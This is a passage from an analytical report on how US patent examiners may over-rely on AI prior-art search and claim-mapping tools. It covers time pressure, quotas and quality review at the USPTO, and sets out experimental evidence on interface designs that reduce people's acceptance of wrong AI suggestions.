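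The missing words have to come from someone who knows the field. The paper concludes that finding the most relevant prior art requires domain expertise, which came from the expert's advice in the experiment. For the lamp, the expert might suggest trying "luminaire" and "photodetector". But such advice also shows a student that the first search was inadequate. A working examiner has to suspect this without being told, and the previous section's experiments suggest that an orderly list of results makes people less likely to suspect it.

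Familiarity with the technology also mattered. The paper calls this a "vintage-specific" skill, meaning one tied to a particular generation of tools, and it considered the students' background in computing. Someone with that background may understand that the software compares texts, and so change the text when the results look too uniform. Knowing what lamp designers call their products is a separate skill. If an office trained its examiners only to operate the software, it would leave out this knowledge of the field, which the software lacks.

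Choudhury and colleagues also looked at examiners' actual searches and found that more experienced examiners added more search terms of their own. This fits the experiment's results, since the added terms could supply what the application leaves out. But it is weaker evidence than the experiment because experience was not randomly assigned. Senior examiners may handle different cases, and adding terms does not necessarily improve a search.

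*Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (Lemley and Sampat, 2009) found that more experienced US examiners were more likely to grant patents, as were examiners who systematically cited less prior art. Experienced examiners could choose better search terms but stop searching sooner. They could also be better at recognising patentable inventions, in which case their higher grant rate would be no cause for concern. Or they could have less time.

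### How much of this was deference

The lower success rate of the machine-learning group does not by itself show that the students deferred to the tool. A user can find the decisive patent because the tool lists it, or by searching further when it does not. The chance of finding it is therefore:

F = q + (1 − q) × r

where q is the chance that the tool lists the patent and r is the chance that the user finds it after the tool has failed to. Automation bias would show up as a fall in r, because the tool's list has persuaded the user to stop looking.

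Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of Boolean users find the patent. If the AI tool lists it for 10% of its users, and only 10% of the rest find it by further searching, the AI group's success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. Had the rest searched as effectively as the Boolean users, the rate would have been 37%, so in this example the AI group does worse only because its further searching was less successful. That could have happened because the students trusted the list, or because the AI tool was poorly suited to further searching. Each student used only one kind of search, so the difference in success between the groups is evidence of how well the tool works when students use it, but it cannot separate these explanations.

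The students' choice of documents to cite comes closer to showing deference. The students had the claims in front of them and could have noticed that a similar-sounding document lacked a claimed feature, so citing it anyway looks like an error of commission. However, business students may not have known enough about the technology to notice, and a student who had found only D1 may have cited it as the best available document without believing that it defeated the claim.

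The result also rests on a single application. Having 221 participants makes the comparison between the groups more reliable for that application but reveals little about others, and the researchers chose this one because its wording differed from the decisive patent's. If the wording had matched, machine learning might well have produced the better results. If it raised the success rate by ten points when the wording matched and lowered it by 20 when it did not, it would help overall as long as the wording differed in fewer than a third of applications, but an experiment with one application cannot measure that share.

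The tool is also old, so the size of the effect in this experiment should not be applied to Similarity Search. Current embedding models are better at connecting "luminaire" with "lamp", although the best agent in PatEx-Bench still failed to retrieve about half of the documents that examiners had cited. The problem of applicants choosing the words will probably persist with newer tools.

Using students is a more debatable weakness. Examiners are scientists and engineers, so they should be better at noticing what a list lacks. But they often work outside their specialism. In a 2016 survey cited in GAO's April 2025 audit, only an estimated 42% of examiners always or often received applications in subjects where their education or earlier work had taught them the existing prior art. Three-quarters had encountered misclassified applications. In more recent USPTO surveys, examiners said that transferring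 a wrongly assigned application takes so long that many do not try. One examiner in GAO's focus groups said that CRISPR and mRNA technologies were not prevalent when they took their degree but are now important in their field. On such applications, an examiner's knowledge may be closer to that of the students than to that of the expert who advised them.

Misclassification also gives AI search an advantage that the experiment did not test. Examiners who search by technology code have trouble finding a patent filed under the wrong code, and that patent clutters the results for the wrong code. A tool that compares texts can find the patent regardless of its code.

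### Documents that examiners did not find themselves

US patent examiners have long received lists of documents from applicants, who have a duty to tell the USPTO about relevant prior art and do so in an information disclosure statement. If examiners tended to accept whatever others gave them, these documents should appear in many of their rejections.

Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2013), in *Do applicant patent citations matter?*, studied the examination records of more than a thousand cases and found that examiners rarely used the applicant's documents to reject claims, relying almost exclusively on documents they had found themselves. Patently-O's *Examiners Ignore Applicant-Submitted Prior Art* (2010) gives figures from a draft of the study, which covered more than 1,500 patents issued in 2007. Applicants had supplied 74% of the references cited on the patents, but only 13% of the prior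 art used in the rejections.

If both percentages describe the same pool of documents and examiners supplied every reference that applicants did not, examiners contributed 26% of the references and 87% of those used in rejections. A document found by the examiner was then about 19 times as likely to appear in a rejection as one from the applicant.

It is harder to tell whether examiners ignored the applicants' documents. In the working paper version of *Do Applicant Patent Citations Matter?*, Cotropia, Lemley and Sampat (2010) wrote that examiners "effectively ignore" almost all of them, while the published abstract says only that examiners rarely use them. The milder wording is safer because an examiner who reads a document and finds it irrelevant leaves much the same record as one who never opens it.

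Robert Budens, then the president of the examiners' union, called the researchers biased. He told Managing IP that they should instead have asked whether the documents the examiners used were as good as the applicants' or better (*Examiners' union criticises Lemley study*). His point about the question is fair. Applicants know what is in their own documents and can write the claims to avoid them, so these documents should defeat the claims less often than ones the applicant had never seen. The sample also included only granted patents, so it left out applications that permanently failed because of the applicant's own disclosure.

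Examiners told GAO that some applicants list large numbers of earlier patents knowing that the examiner may not have time to review them all, but USPTO officials attributed the long lists to applicants' fear of being accused of withholding something. Since January 2025 the office has charged fees that rise as the number of references passes 50, 100 and 200, according to *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025), a review of the year by the law firm Wolf Greenfield. These fees may shorten the lists.

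In 2024 the USPTO tested how much applicants' reference lists affect examiners' decisions. Its research unit of 36 experienced examiners first recorded how long they spent reviewing the lists. For applications with more than 100 references, the review took less than an hour in about 29% of cases, or under 36 seconds per document, and three to four hours in about 41%. In the second phase, one group of examiners decided whether the application was patentable before reading the applicant's list. According to the preliminary results in GAO's audit, about 93% of them did not change their first office action after reading it.

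The USPTO could reasonably take this as a sign that its examiners' own searches are good enough, but anchoring could also explain it. The examiners had already reached a decision when they opened the list, and anchoring could pull them towards it just as easily as it pulled the radiologists towards the AI's rating, especially when changing their decision would mean rewriting the office action. To find out which explanation is right, someone else would have to read both sets of documents and judge whether the applicant's were stronger, which is also the comparison Budens asked for. If the changes were important, 7% is not negligible, since the office receives more than half a million applications a year.

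This evidence counts against a general tendency to defer, as does the reception of the USPTO's early AI tools. Examiners had run more than 1.3 million searches with them by September 2023, but in the office's surveys that year examiners complained that the tools prolonged their work and were not yet useful. In early 2024, 46% were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied with their prior-art search tools, including those that did not use AI. People who find a tool slow and unhelpful are unlikely to defer to it, though they may reject its good suggestions, like the recruiters who overruled an AI they knew to be nearly perfect.

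An applicant's list differs from an AI tool's, though. The applicant wants the patent, so the examiner has an obvious reason for suspicion. The list may also be long and may not show which document is most important. Similarity Search has no stake in the outcome and ranks its results, and the office instructs examiners to use it. Examiners also choose the text they enter. They could therefore come to regard its results as documents "they found themselves", which are the documents examiners rely on almost exclusively. If so, their independence from applicants would not protect them from depending on the tool. It could even increase that dependence, because an examiner who skips the applicant's list loses one of the few sources that might have contained D2.

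A search report from another patent office is a closer comparison, because a professional searcher with no interest in the outcome has picked a few documents for their relevance. An examiner who based a rejection on such a report might have deferred to it or might have recognised good work. To tell which, a researcher would need to know not only how often the foreign documents appear in rejections, but also whether the examiner searched independently and what happened when the foreign report missed something. The same difficulty applies to the ASAP! pilot, in which the examiner received the AI's list through the applicant's file.

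### Less time, less searching and more grants

Time is a simpler explanation for some of what looks like deference. It was affecting examiners' decisions well before the USPTO introduced AI search.

US examiners get less time for each application as they rise in seniority. In GAO's example of a fishing lure application, the most senior examiner would have less than half the junior examiner's hours. Researchers can therefore compare the same person's work on the same kind of technology before and after a promotion reduces the hours. Within a technology group, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so a promoted examiner should not be getting easier ones.

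The results come from USPTO staff records and 1.4 million applications that the office finished with between 2002 and 2012. As examiners had less time, they searched less actively for prior art, made fewer rejections for obviousness and granted more patents. This may explain part of the pattern that Lemley and Sampat found, since the experienced examiners in their study also had less time.

Promotion gives examiners less time per application, but it also brings experience and, at one stage, the authority to sign office actions without a colleague's approval. An analysis has to separate these from the effect of time. The additional grants are mistakes only if examiners would have correctly refused them with more time, since allowing a good application sooner does no harm. But the fall in searching makes this harmless explanation less likely, because it would be a coincidence if the searches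 that examiners dropped were always useless.

Time pressure affects obviousness rejections most because they take the most work. The examiner has to write an argument for combining documents and then defend it, while allowing the claim is quicker. If a tool drafted the argument, rejecting a claim would take almost as little work as allowing it, and examiners might make some of the sound obviousness rejections that they now lack time for. They might also send out unsound ones, since the language models in the PatRe benchmark often raised obviousness where the examiner had not. Either change could lower an office's grant rate, so the office could not tell from the rate alone which had happened.

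The older data also make it harder to measure automation bias from the USPTO's own statistics. Examiners who searched too little in 2010 could not have been deferring to Similarity Search, which did not yet exist. In 2025 the office made Similarity Search compulsory and also raised examiners' production targets. If examiners now type fewer of their own queries than they did in 2024, the tool's list of results may have made them complacent, or the higher targets may have left them no time. Comparing the two years could not separate these causes.

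### What examiners gain from checking

For its 2025 audit, GAO held six focus groups with nearly 50 randomly selected examiners. Examiners in most of the groups said they often did not complete a thorough search because they lacked time, and some thought they could probably find more relevant prior art with more time. Examiners have roughly 20 hours per application on average and spend eight to ten of them searching. They can ask for more time, but one examiner called doing so "a cardinal sin" in their part of the office, and another had not known it was possible.

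The USPTO measures examiners' output in counts. A first office action earns 1.25 counts and later ones earn up to 0.5. One examiner reported having four hours for a final rejection, even when the applicant had rewritten every claim. Examiners will probably be most tempted to rely on a tool's list at this stage. If the lamp's applicant adds a new feature after the first rejection, the examiner may need to search again but has only a few hours to read, search and write.

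The count system gives the examiner some reason to avoid an error of commission, because the applicant's objection comes at the stage that earns the examiner the least credit. It gives no such reason to avoid missing D2. In the earlier formula p × L > c, a tight quota raises c, the burden of another search, while the reward system keeps L, the examiner's own loss from a mistake, fairly small.

Examiners can earn bonuses for output and timeliness, but GAO found no similar rewards for quality. One examiner in the focus groups said that examiners could survive poor marks for quality but would lose their jobs if they missed the output target. In fiscal year 2021 the office gave quality and output equal weight in its appraisals and put more emphasis on finding the best prior art early. The office had not assessed whether these changes affected how thoroughly examiners worked.

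The examiners' conduct suggests that they care about more than their bonuses. In all six focus groups, they described working unpaid hours or during paid leave to meet their targets, and the office's surveys contain the same complaint. They could have met the targets by searching less, and the promotion data suggest that many also do this to some extent. Because of this extra work, the official hours understate how long a careful examination takes.

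GAO particularly criticized supervisors' reviews of examiners' work. The guidance calls for at least two reviews per examiner each quarter, or about 6% of office actions. Supervisors do not have to choose the cases at random, and they can exclude some of the errors they find from the examiner's evaluation. GAO also found that an examiner could pass even if every reviewed office action contained an error.

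The way the office calculates error rates makes that last finding less surprising. For more senior examiners, it divides the number of reviews that found a clear error by all the office actions the examiner issued that year, including those that weren't reviewed. If eight reviews cover 6% of an examiner's office actions, the examiner issued about 133. Clear errors in all eight would give an error rate of only 6%, while dividing by the eight reviewed actions would give 100%. With so few reviews, the official rate cannot rise much above 6%, however poor the work is.

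A separate quality office reviews a random selection of office actions, checking both the prior-art search and the decision. In fiscal year 2023, it found compliance of 92% to 98% with each of the four main legal requirements, but only 84% of patents met all four. Examiners had AI search at the time but no generative tool, so any increase in errors after the patent office introduces a generative tool would have to be measured against a baseline of about 16%.

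According to Wolf Greenfield, USPTO supervisors must now review every office action, including those of experienced examiners. Supervisors can therefore no longer choose convenient cases, but they have much less time for each one. A supervisor with 12 examiners who each issued 133 office actions a year would have about 1,600 to review, or seven every working day, on top of other duties. At that rate, a supervisor could notice a missing claim or an incoherent argument but could rarely repeat a search. A supervisor who, like the examiner, reads the AI's draft before reading D1 is also open to the same influence.

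### Whether AI gives examiners time or raises their quotas

In 2019 the USPTO gave examiners about 9% more time on average. It reports that the number of office actions failing to meet legal requirements then fell by 27%, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023. This is the most encouraging evidence that extra time improves decisions, but it only compares two years, and GAO noted that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect. USPTO officials argue that giving examiners still more time brings diminishing returns. In its response to GAO's audit, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Patent Office Focuses on Backlog as GAO Flags Quality Issues* (2025), the office called balancing quality, time and cost a "well-documented challenge".

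The time available for each application has since fallen. Examiners must now meet 100% of their production goal, up from 95%, with no corresponding rise in pay, according to Wolf Greenfield. For an examiner who just meets the target and has an allowance of 20 hours per application, the change cuts the time for each one from about 21 hours (20 ÷ 0.95) to 20. That lost hour is more than half of what such an examiner gained from the 2019 increase. Examiners who already exceeded the target, perhaps to earn a bonus, may notice no change.

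An AI tool therefore has to save the examiner at the minimum about an hour per application before they have more time than in 2024. Beyond that, the effect depends on how the office uses the time saved. The table uses a hypothetical case in which the tool cuts an examiner's routine work from eight of 20 hours to six.

| Office's choice | Total hours | Routine work | Searching and judgement | Change in output |
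|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 8 | 12 | – |
| Tool, same target | 20 | 6 | 14 | none |
| Tool, target takes the whole saving | 18 | 6 | 12 | +11% |
| Tool, target assumes twice the real saving | 16 | 6 | 10 | +25% |

The last row is the worrying one because the examiner has less time for judgement than before, even though the tool saves two hours. The office expected it to save four. Checking the tool's output also takes time, and a target that leaves this out will push examiners towards skipping the check.

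When GAO audited the office in 2025, the office had not published a measurement of the hours its AI search tools saved. It recorded how often examiners used the tools but had not assessed whether they found more appropriate prior art. Without this information, it is difficult to set a target that reflects what the tools can do. So far, the office appears to be raising quotas more than returning time to examiners, since the backlog measures in GAO's November 2026 audit pair AI search with heavier workloads. This evidence does not show what will happen with generative tools, which could save far more time than a search tool.

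The USPTO's backlog of unexamined applications reached about 838,000 in January 2025, and the office wants to bring it below 599,000, a level it last had in 2020. Long waits hurt inventors who need a patent to raise money and competitors who cannot tell what they will be allowed to make. USPTO (2026) announced in April that first office actions had outnumbered new applications within a fiscal year for the first time in nearly a decade, and that the backlog had fallen to about 777,000. By August it was about 756,000.

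At the average pace since January 2025, the backlog would reach the target in 2029, but GAO considers reaching it unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in fiscal year 2025, and it was still 7.6% in August 2026. For a staff of about 8,900, that is a rise from roughly 260 departures a year to 680. The average wait for a final decision has grown by 11% since January 2025, even though the backlog has shrunk.

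Former officials and the examiners' union told GAO that the heavier workload could itself keep departures high. Those departures would matter for AI search as well as for the backlog. If the experienced examiners who leave are the ones who would have thought of "luminaire", their replacements will have less training and fewer search terms of their own, and may depend more on the list.

Graham reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner, has suggested a better use of the time. He expects AI agents to speed up examination "because you can pick up the phone and have conversations". An examiner could call the lamp's applicant and quickly learn when the delay starts and what the fixed interval is for, which isn't possible with a search tool. But since October 2025 the office has paid examiners for only one interview per round of examination, and a second one needs a supervisor's approval.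 Unless that rule changes, an examiner who saves an hour with AI will earn more by starting the next application than by making the call.

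## How the design of review changes deference

A patent office that gives examiners an AI tool also decides when the tool's output appears, how much of it appears, and what an examiner has to do before accepting it. Experiments suggest that these choices affect how often people accept wrong suggestions, and that some popular ones, such as adding an explanation, can make people accept them more often. The participants were mostly radiologists, physicians or paid online volunteers, and none were patent examiners, so applying the results to the lamp claim involves some guesswork.

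### When people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

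The average combines two opposite patterns. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same screen and an AI that was 73% accurate at both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. If so, an examiner who knows lighting may benefit from a tool's assessment of the lamp claim, while one working outside their specialism may overrule it wrongly.

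Newer AI has not changed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

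The law requires an examiner to decide patentability, so a patent office cannot simply give the decision to the AI tool if the tool does better. The practical comparison is between an examiner with the tool and one without it. Average accuracy can rise even while wrong suggestions do more damage, so the most useful experiments report results separately for right and wrong advice.

### Searching before the list appears

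An office could hide the Similarity Search list until the examiner has run some queries and recorded a provisional view of each claim feature. In the lamp example, the examiner would have to choose search terms before seeing any results, which is when they are most likely to think of "luminaire". By the time D1 appeared, the examiner would already know that the claim requires a fixed delay.

Some evidence suggests that the order in which people see information matters. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw an anchoring number either before or after the background information for an estimate. When they saw the number first, their estimates were, on average, 51% of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68% when they saw it afterwards.

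A trial with a language model was less encouraging. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some could use the model from the start, while others had to give their own answers first. The first group averaged 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group scored 8.9 points higher. However, the model alone scored 87%, so following it was usually right. Independent judgement should help most when the advice is wrong, but the trial did not test those cases separately.

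People who answer before seeing advice may still abandon a good answer. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities, then saw advice from a language model and could revise their answers. The researchers made half of the advice bad. On the logic questions, participants without any special safeguard kept their own answer in only 44% of the cases where the advice was bad.

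An examiner who searches before seeing the tool's list may also find a document that the tool would never have listed. Suppose the tool lists D2 half the time, an examiner searching first finds it 30% of the time, and an examiner who has already seen a list without it finds it by further searching only 10% of the time. Searching first then gives a 65% chance of finding D2 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), compared with 55% for starting from the list. These figures are invented, and they assume that an examiner searching first is as likely to find D2 when the tool misses it as when the tool lists it. The gain is smaller if D2's vocabulary makes it hard for both the examiner and the tool to find.

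The extra time may be modest. Everett's physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they started with the AI, a difference that could also be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds, or 15%, after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. Changing the order would add little time for examiners who would have run the same queries anyway.

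Asking examiners for a provisional verdict is riskier than asking them for a provisional search, because their own verdict can become an anchor. That may be why so few examiners in the USPTO's 2024 test changed their office actions after reading the applicant's documents. A person's verdict can also anchor the tool. Everett and colleagues found signs that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis had followed the physician's answer, even though it had been told to analyse the case first. A patent office can prevent this by sending the tool the application without the examiner's notes.

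### Making the examiner stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they can complete it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 online participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

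The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Any of the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing people to think helped considerably when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen the wrong suggestion. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, participants with a forcing design were no more accurate than those who saw the suggestion immediately, so they must have benefited slightly less from the good suggestions.

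Later work with language models has produced mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered the what-if question. But none of the prompts significantly reduced acceptance compared with having no prompt, and a statistical model that allowed for individual differences did not confirm the advantage of looking for assumptions. Readers could therefore take the abstract's statement that this prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" as a stronger finding than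 the results support.

The wording of a prompt probably matters a lot. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people became better at spotting flawed claims when questions led them to reason about a language model's answer. In the lamp case, before accepting the row for feature (c), the examiner might have to copy out the words in D1 that set the length of the delay. D1 contains no such words, so the examiner would discover the error. A checkbox labelled "Have you checked this row?" takes less time, but the examiner can easily tick it without reading anything.

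Neither prompt would help with D2. To reduce omissions, the screen would need a step about the search, such as entering two other names for a bicycle lamp and a query that uses them. None of these forcing experiments included an open-ended search, so it is unknown whether this would work.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, even though it ought to help an examiner notice faulty reasoning. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested 308 people on difficult factual questions and showed them a language model's answers, some of which were wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%.

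The overall effect of an explanation therefore depends on how often the tool is right. In this experiment, explanations raised people's accuracy by 11.0 points when the model was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If a is the share of answers that are right, the average change in points is:

11.0 × a − 4.6 × (1 − a)

This is positive whenever the model is right more than about 29% of the time. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, explanations would raise accuracy by about 9.4 points, even though people would accept more of its errors. An office that looked only at average accuracy would not notice the extra errors.

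This may help reconcile the two meta-analyses. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Their 2026 update found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave an explanation, but this was an exploratory comparison between experiments that also differed in other ways. Neither result shows that explanations help people reject bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

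The form of an AI's explanation can also affect how accurate its users are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats produced no significant improvement.

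Part of that advantage came from better advice. The model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 65% for its top suggestion in the ranked list. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in one analysis that accounted for this difference. Another analysis found no significant benefit, but it included only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, which excluded the cases where the format could matter most.

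More worryingly, when the top diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists followed it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. They followed a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation in 25% to 31% of cases. Listing alternatives therefore did not encourage radiologists to consider them, perhaps because a wrong answer looks more carefully chosen at the top of a list. A claim-mapping tool that offered five possible combinations of documents, starting with D1 and D3, could have the same effect.

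For the false row about D1, a summary might state that the lamp "resumes full output following a period of dimming, which corresponds to the claimed delay". This sounds reasonable but leaves out the button. Step-by-step reasoning would be safer if it set out what feature (c) requires, what D1 describes, and why the two match, because the examiner could then see that the last step fails. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people agreed with 83.3% of wrong answers that had a consistent explanation, but with only 69.7% of those whose explanation contradicted itself. Longer reasoning takes more time to read, though, and Spitzer's step-by-step explanations were about three times as long as the standard output.

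### A quoted passage for every feature

The screen could show feature (c) beside the sentence from D1 that supposedly discloses it, instead of explaining why D1 discloses a delay. The examiner would read "returns to full brightness when the rider presses the button" and could reject the row within seconds. Because checking takes so little effort, even an examiner in a hurry has a reason to do it.

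The evidence is better for showing sources than for showing explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, adding source links to answers without explanations reduced people's agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and increased their agreement with right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. When answers came with both sources and an explanation, people agreed with 76.9% of the wrong ones, so much of the benefit disappeared.

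Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. People who opened a source also spent longer on the question, 2.1 minutes compared with 1.1. More careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so these figures do not show how much the sources themselves helped. Still, they are some reason to show the source passage on the screen, where an examiner can read it without opening a link.

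The quoted passage has to be long enough to show the mistake. If the tool quotes only "returns to full brightness", the quotation is accurate but leaves out the button. The tool should also show the closest passage when it reports that a feature is absent. If it wrongly marked (c) as missing from D2, the words "after a preset interval" beside the "no" would give the examiner a chance to correct the error.

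None of this helps if the tool never retrieved D2, because there is no passage to quote. A well-sourced mapping might even discourage the examiner from looking further. When the model's answer was right, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 71.4% of the time if they saw only the answer, but 12.7% of the time if they also saw an explanation and sources. Losing interest is reasonable once a factual question has been answered, but a patent examiner might do so just as easily when the search has returned only relevant documents and missed the best one.

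### Confidence scores and blank rows

A tool could show how confident it is in each row of a claim mapping, so that examiners know which rows to check. Experiments offer little evidence that a confidence figure alone helps. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference. In Buçinca's experiment, people who saw a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

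Warnings about uncertainty can also make people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. One group in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* saw the model's uncertain words highlighted. On the logic questions, the share of people who resisted bad advice rose from 44% to 62%, while the share who followed good advice fell from 66% to 52%, although the fall could be chance. People also took longer with the highlighting and rated the model less favourably. A plain disclaimer worked better on these questions. It improved the balance between following good advice and rejecting bad advice and added almost no time, but it did not reliably improve that balance in the estimation task. Neither the highlighting nor the disclaimer significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

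More specific guidance may work better, as it did for the physicians who saw cues about how much to trust each of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. A useful cue for the lamp would identify the doubtful row and give the reason, such as "no time period found in this passage".

Some evidence also supports hiding a suggestion when the tool is uncertain. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI system's estimate of the probability of disease. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the average opinion of five specialists. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent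 and reduced it when the estimated probability was in the middle of the range.

A claim-mapping tool could follow the same principle by abstaining, which means leaving a row blank when its confidence is low. The examiner would then have to compare feature (c) with D1 unaided, which would take longer than checking a suggestion but no longer than working without AI. The effect may not be identical, because the examiner could infer from the blank row that the feature was difficult for the tool, while Agarwal's radiologists had no such hint when they worked without AI.

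The remaining rows could also become harder to check carefully. Suppose a tool gets 10 of 100 rows wrong and leaves 20 blank, including seven of the wrong ones. Only three of the other 80 are wrong, so the error rate in those rows falls from 10% to about 4%, and an examiner may start to skim them. Errors made with high confidence also remain, and the false row about D1 could be one of them because its wording is so close to the claim's. A relevance score on D1 also does not indicate whether a better document is missing.

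### Arguments without a verdict

For obviousness, the tool could set out arguments on both sides and leave any conclusion, such as "obvious over D1 in view of D3", to the examiner. One side of the screen would give the reasons for moving D3's timer to the bicycle lamp, and the other would give the reasons against, such as the risk of dazzling a driver and the differences between porches and traffic.

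The closest experimental test is in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, where one group received the model's reasoning but had to work out the answer from it. On the logic questions, this raised the share of people who resisted bad advice from 44% to 63%. In the estimation task, it also led some people to ignore good advice, perhaps because working out the recommended figure took too much effort. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, people who had to work out the figure spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw it directly.

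Counter-arguments can also help when the tool gives a verdict. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model gave arguments for a different answer when the user's trust in it was high. Over-reliance in those situations fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. When trust was low, the model gave arguments for its own answer instead, and under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Neither experiment tested a balanced set of arguments with no verdict, so the case for that design is plausible but weak.

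A balanced display is also hard to write. Three strong reasons for obviousness and two weak ones against it would effectively tell the examiner what to decide, so the office would have to check whether the tool's arguments are consistently stronger for one side. The arguments also depend on which documents the tool has found. It would help if the display included the line "No single document found has all three features." This is true of D1 and D3, and it gives the examiner a specific reason to search for a bicycle lamp with a timer. Without that line, the examiner could weigh the arguments about porches carefully and still miss D2.

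### Dividing the work

An office could also decide which work goes to the tool, which to the examiner, and which to both. Agarwal and colleagues make the most detailed case for having AI and people work separately. In their study, an AI system and radiologists had complementary information, and an ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. In practice, the radiologists made two mistakes that cancelled out the benefit.

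One was to give the AI's evidence too little weight. The other was to treat it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues describe how a radiologist's estimate changes in this way:

new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Suppose a radiologist starts at 20%, and the AI's output, considered alone, multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The formula gives new odds of about 0.52, or a probability of 34%. If the AI had found something new, the correct odds would be 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%, so the radiologist's estimate would be too low. If the AI had only reacted to the same shadow the radiologist had already considered, the correct probability would still be 20%, and the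 estimate would be too high.

An examiner could make the second mistake with D1 by taking the tool's agreement as confirmation that D1 discloses feature (c), when both relied on the words "return to full brightness" and neither found a delay.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist using AI. For one lung condition, radiologists would handle up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output, and the AI would handle the rest. A radiologist's reading costs about $10, and this division would save about $4.90 per patient while reducing errors. Giving radiologists the AI's output for every case would save nothing, because they took about 4% longer with it. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist using AI.

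Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, also want radiologists and AI to take on different work. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that this does not show cause and effect. Their 2024 analysis included only three experiments that had divided a task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Having a person revise the AI's work is not always worthwhile. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites a study in which people edited a language model's labels of whether documents were relevant to a search, with no obvious benefit over using the model alone.

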